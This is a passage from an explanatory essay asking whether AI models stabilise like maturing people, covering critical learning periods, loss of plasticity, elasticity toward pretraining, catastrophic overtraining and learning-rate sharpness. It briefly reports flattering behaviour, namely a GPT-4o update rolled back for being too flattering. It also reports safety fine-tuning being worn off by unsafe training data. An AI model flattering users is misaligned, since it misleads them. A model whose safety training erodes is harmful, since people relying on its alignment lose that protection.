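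Drift in a model is more like a change in a person's own level of a trait than a change in their rank among other people. Suppose three companies' models refuse 10, 20 and 30 per cent of a set of requests, and after updates they refuse 30, 40 and 50 per cent. Their rank order stays the same, but all three have drifted. The best-known evidence that personality settles is about rank order, which is the wrong kind of stability for this analogy.

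Personality also gives less support to the second premise than vision does. Behavioural genetics research suggests that personality becomes more stable with age mainly because of environmental influences. One likely reason is that adults' surroundings change less than children's do. If so, a change in surroundings would make adults' personalities less stable.

### Blurred pictures early in training

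The third premise has some experimental support. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) imitated amblyopia in neural networks. In people with amblyopia, one eye sees poorly because of a cataract, squint or similar defect in childhood, and correcting the defect later may not restore normal sight.

The researchers trained a network to recognize objects in CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs 32 pixels wide. To imitate a cataract, they shrank each picture to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarged it again, which removed the fine detail. After a certain number of epochs (passes through the training pictures), they switched to sharp pictures and trained the network for another 160 epochs. If the blur lasted longer than the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never became as accurate as one trained only on sharp pictures, and in the worst cases it made three times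 as many errors.

In a second experiment, the blur lasted 40 epochs but began at different times. It did the most lasting damage when it began around epoch 30, while the network was still improving quickly, and little or none when it began later. Turning the pictures upside down did no lasting damage at any stage, which Achille and colleagues compare to how adults adapt to inverting lenses. Replacing the pictures with random noise did less harm than blurring them. The researchers explain that the network learns nothing about pictures from noise, but learns from blurred ones that pictures have no fine detail.

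Achille and colleagues found a similar, somewhat longer sensitive period when they kept the learning rate constant. This suggests that the period is not just a side effect of the common practice of lowering the learning rate during training, which could make later steps too small to repair the damage. They also found a sensitive period in other types of network.

To look for the cause, they measured the weights' total Fisher information, the same measure of sensitivity that elastic weight consolidation uses. It rose steeply early in training and then fell, even though accuracy was still improving slowly. The harm from a temporary blur followed much the same curve. In a network trained on blurred pictures, the last layer had the most influence on the output. If the pictures became sharp early enough, influence shifted to the middle layers, as in a normal network, but it hardly shifted if they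 became sharp only after the sensitive period.

*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports these periods in much simpler networks, whose output is a linear function of the input, and shows that they depend on the number of layers and the structure of the data. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) notes that earlier studies showed the periods come early but not exactly when, and proposes a way to find them during training.

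These experiments show that early training can limit what a network learns later, but not that a mature network's answers resist change. Achille and colleagues measured accuracy at the end of training, after the network had seen many sharp pictures. A period of blurred pictures late in training might have changed many of the answers a user would have received, before the sharp pictures changed them back.

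### Networks that stop learning

A network that trains on new tasks for long enough can lose much of its ability to learn. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare et al., 2023) reports this loss of plasticity in networks trained on a sequence of thousands of tasks based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

One suspected cause is that some units stop responding. The earlier network with two hidden units computes 3 × max(0, 2x) + 4 × max(0, x), so it turns 5 into 50. If a large training step changes the second unit's incoming weight from 1 to −1, and all the inputs are positive, that unit gives zero every time. A small change to either of its weights then makes no difference to the network's output, so their gradients are zero and gradient descent never changes those weights again.

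Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a few selected units to new starting values while the rest of the network trains as usual. The reset units can then learn again.

An inactive unit is probably the closest thing in an ordinary network to a connection that closes by itself, but it does not preserve the network's old answers. In the example, the output for an input of 5 falls from 50 to 30 when the unit stops responding, and further training can still change the other unit. A network can therefore be bad at learning new things and still forget old ones.

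*Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) treats forgetting and loss of plasticity as separate obstacles to continual learning. It also gives evidence that deep linear networks do not lose plasticity. These networks do have sensitive periods, so sensitive periods and loss of plasticity probably have different causes, and neither is a general process of growing up.

### The pull of pretraining

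The behaviour a language model learns first might resist change. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models are elastic, meaning that fine-tuning moves a model away from its pretraining behaviour, but the model easily returns to it with further training.

They first tested whether a model can be trained back towards an earlier version of itself more easily than forward towards a later one. They fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets, saved each model after every third of the data and collected the saved versions' answers to new prompts. Then they trained earlier versions on later versions' answers, and vice versa. In all 27 comparisons, the training loss was lower when the later version learned from the earlier one. For Llama 2 7B on a set of general instructions, the loss was 0.167 when the last version learned from the first and 0.235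 in the reverse direction. In the closest comparison, the losses were 0.1719 and 0.1721.

The results are consistent, but the training loss also depends on how predictable the answers are. If the earlier versions wrote more predictable answers, training on them would give a lower loss even if the model had no tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour.

In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues tested how quickly fine-tuning wears off. They trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones, and did the same with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe or positive examples started out better but deteriorated faster and ended up worse. After the initial drop, the decline slowed. The initial drop was faster in larger models and in versions of one small model, TinyLlama, that were pretrained on more data.

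In this experiment too, it is hard to tell whether the models returned to old behaviour or learned new behaviour. The second round of training directly rewarded unsafe or negative text, so the models would have produced more of it even if pretraining had no influence. A better test would be to train them on something unrelated to safety and then check whether their answers became more like the base model's.

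The theory behind the spring comparison is that a disturbance affects a model's fit to each dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size:

|D₁| × ΔKL₁ = |D₂| × ΔKL₂

Here |D₁| and |D₂| are the sizes of the pretraining and fine-tuning datasets, and ΔKL is the change in how far the model's distribution diverges from that of each dataset. If the pretraining dataset is 1,000 times as large, a disturbance that changes the divergence from it by 0.001 changes the divergence from the fine-tuning dataset by 1. But the proof treats the model as an ideal compressor trained on all the data together, whereas developers train on one dataset after another. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the idea to individual examples, arguing that those whose answers differ most from the ones the aligned model would give do the most to pull it back towards its pretrained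 behaviour.

Even if Ji and colleagues are right, elasticity is a poor reason to expect a chatbot's answers to stay the same. How it talks to users and what it refuses come largely from fine-tuning, and those are the effects that further training undoes. Early training may have a lasting influence, but that influence would make the finished model's responses fragile.

### Longer pretraining can make a model easier to damage

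*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) makes almost exactly the comparison the analogy requires, between younger and older versions of one model, OLMo-1B. This openly available model has about a billion weights. Its developers published versions from different points in its pretraining, which ran to 3 trillion tokens.

Before fine-tuning, the versions trained for longer were better. But when the researchers fine-tuned each version to follow instructions, the one trained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. It scored up to 3 per cent lower on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2 per cent lower on ARC, a set of science questions. Overall, it was about as good as a version trained on half as many tokens, 1.5 trillion. The researchers had chosen the learning rate for each version that gave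 the best performance on the fine-tuning task. They call the effect catastrophic overtraining.

The results depended on the type of fine-tuning. When the same versions were fine-tuned to answer questions about images, the older ones did better at the new task but lost more of their earlier abilities.

To find out why, Springer and colleagues pretrained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens. They added random noise to the weights and measured the change in perplexity (e raised to the average penalty per token, where lower is better). The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. At first, longer pretraining improved a model faster than it increased the damage, but beyond a certain point the damage grew faster.

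The researchers also analysed a simple linear network that learns the features of its data one by one, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ removes an error of σ². But noise in the weights also distorts every feature the network has learned, which adds an error of 2dγ²σ, where d is the width of the network and γ the size of the noise. Learning the feature therefore changes the total error by

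(2dγ² − σ)σ

Suppose 2dγ² is 1. Learning a feature of strength 3 removes an error of 9 and adds an error of 3, so the noisy network's total error falls. Learning a feature of strength 0.5 removes 0.25 and adds 0.5, so its total error rises. Late in training only weak features are left to learn, and learning them improves the network's performance without noise but worsens it with noise.

These results conflict with a simple reading of the spring formula, which suggests that more pretraining data should make a model's fit to that data harder to disturb. They also differ from what Achille and colleagues found in image networks, where total Fisher information fell late in training. One possible reason is that those networks saw the same pictures many times, until they had almost stopped improving, while language models usually see most of their data once and are still improving when pretraining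 ends.

The effect may not matter for every model. Springer and colleagues did not find it in OLMo models with 7 billion weights, which had also trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per weight, compared with 3,000 for the smaller model. Nobody has shown that the effect depends on this ratio, but if it does, it would appear in the larger models at roughly 17 trillion tokens.

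### Whether the learning rate is to blame

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) offer a different explanation in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*. They propose that models become fragile because developers lower the learning rate during pretraining. Their explanation relies on sharpness, a measure of how strongly the loss curves around the current weights.

Suppose a single weight is a distance w from its best value and the loss is ½sw², where s is the sharpness. The gradient is sw, so one training step with learning rate η changes the distance from w to (1 − ηs)w. The distance shrinks only if s is less than 2/η. At a learning rate of 0.1, training can settle only where the sharpness is below 20. If the developer lowers the rate to 0.01, training can settle where the sharpness is almost 200. If someone then fine-tunes the model at the old rate of 0.1, each step multiplies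 the distance by about −19, and the weight moves far from its best value.

Rofin and colleagues estimated sharpness in five language models by adding noise to the weights and measuring the KL divergence between the outputs before and after. Sharpness rose during pretraining in all five. Two of the models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, had trained for a long time at a constant learning rate before their developers lowered it. Their sharpness stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose steeply once it began to fall. When the researchers fine-tuned versions of SmolLM3 from different stages of pretraining, forgetting also jumped at the point where the learning rate had started to fall.

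This timing is good evidence that the number of tokens is not the whole explanation, though Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove causation. Springer and colleagues had recognized that the published OLMo-1B versions differed in their learning rates. When they trained their own small models, they lowered the rate to zero in every case, and longer pretraining still made the models more fragile. But the longer runs also spent more steps at low learning rates, so this experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of more tokens from the effect of low learning rates.

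Lowering the learning rate makes each training step change a model less, so the model appears to be maturing. But if Rofin and colleagues are right, it leaves the model easier to disturb once someone trains it at a higher rate. They suggest keeping the rate higher in pretraining, or lowering it for a shorter time, and fine-tuning at the lowest rate at which the model still learns the new task. In their tests on four models with a billion weights each, lower fine-tuning rates caused less forgetting even when the models had learned the new data equally well.

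### An agent designed to settle

A network can control its own rate of change if someone builds it to do so. Pae (2026), in *Same World, Differently Given*, describes a simulated agent that moves around a grid of 23 by 7 cells and learns to predict what it will observe next. A list of 12 numbers, g, carries the agent's history from one episode to the next and affects how it encodes each observation. At every step, the agent updates it by the rule

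g_new = (1 − α) × g_old + α × candidate

where the candidate is a new value based on the latest observation, the last action and the old g, and α is the update rate.

Pae compared three versions. With α fixed at 0.05, g grew without levelling off. With α fixed at 0.80, the agent overwrote most of g at every step, and its size stayed roughly flat. In the third version, a small additional network set α between 0.03 and 0.30 at each step, depending partly on recent prediction errors. This was the only version in which g grew and then levelled off.

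Even then, the agent did not reliably become less open to change. In undisturbed runs, the typical update rate was 0.285 in the first third and 0.280 in the last, close to the upper limit. When Pae distorted some of the agent's observations during the middle third, the rate fell from 0.279 to 0.229. This suggests that a disturbance can make the agent less open to change, but the difference from the undisturbed runs was not statistically significant (p = 0.075).

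The agent's steadiest behaviour was its movement around the grid, which stayed much the same throughout, partly because Pae had frozen the weights that determine its actions. The system is the clearest case of growth followed by stability, but it had a special mechanism for producing that pattern.

### Why ordinary weights do not settle by themselves

Ordinary training has no mechanism like those that close sensitive periods in animals. The developer sets the learning rate, and can lower it for months and then raise it for the next round of training. Raising it requires changing only one setting, whereas reopening an animal's sensitive period requires drugs, enzymes or transplanted cells.

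Long use does not protect useful weights from change. A developer can freeze them or penalise changes to them, as in elastic weight consolidation, but has to choose to do so. An inactive unit stops changing without a developer's intervention, but this can happen to a useful unit as easily as to a useless one.

The analogy also omits differences in experience. A 40-year-old teacher will probably spend next year among much the same people and problems as this year, which will mostly reinforce what they have already learned. A developer can train a model on data unlike almost anything it has learned to produce. When Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, the model received only the data they chose, without ordinary experience to reinforce its usual answers.

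Unlike a person, a model can exist in many versions at once. One company can turn a set of weights into a medical assistant, another can turn the same weights into a programming tool, and a third can keep the original. Developers can also undo a change completely by going back to a saved version, as OpenAI did after an update made GPT-4o too flattering. Or they can retire a model that has never changed and offer a different one under the same name.
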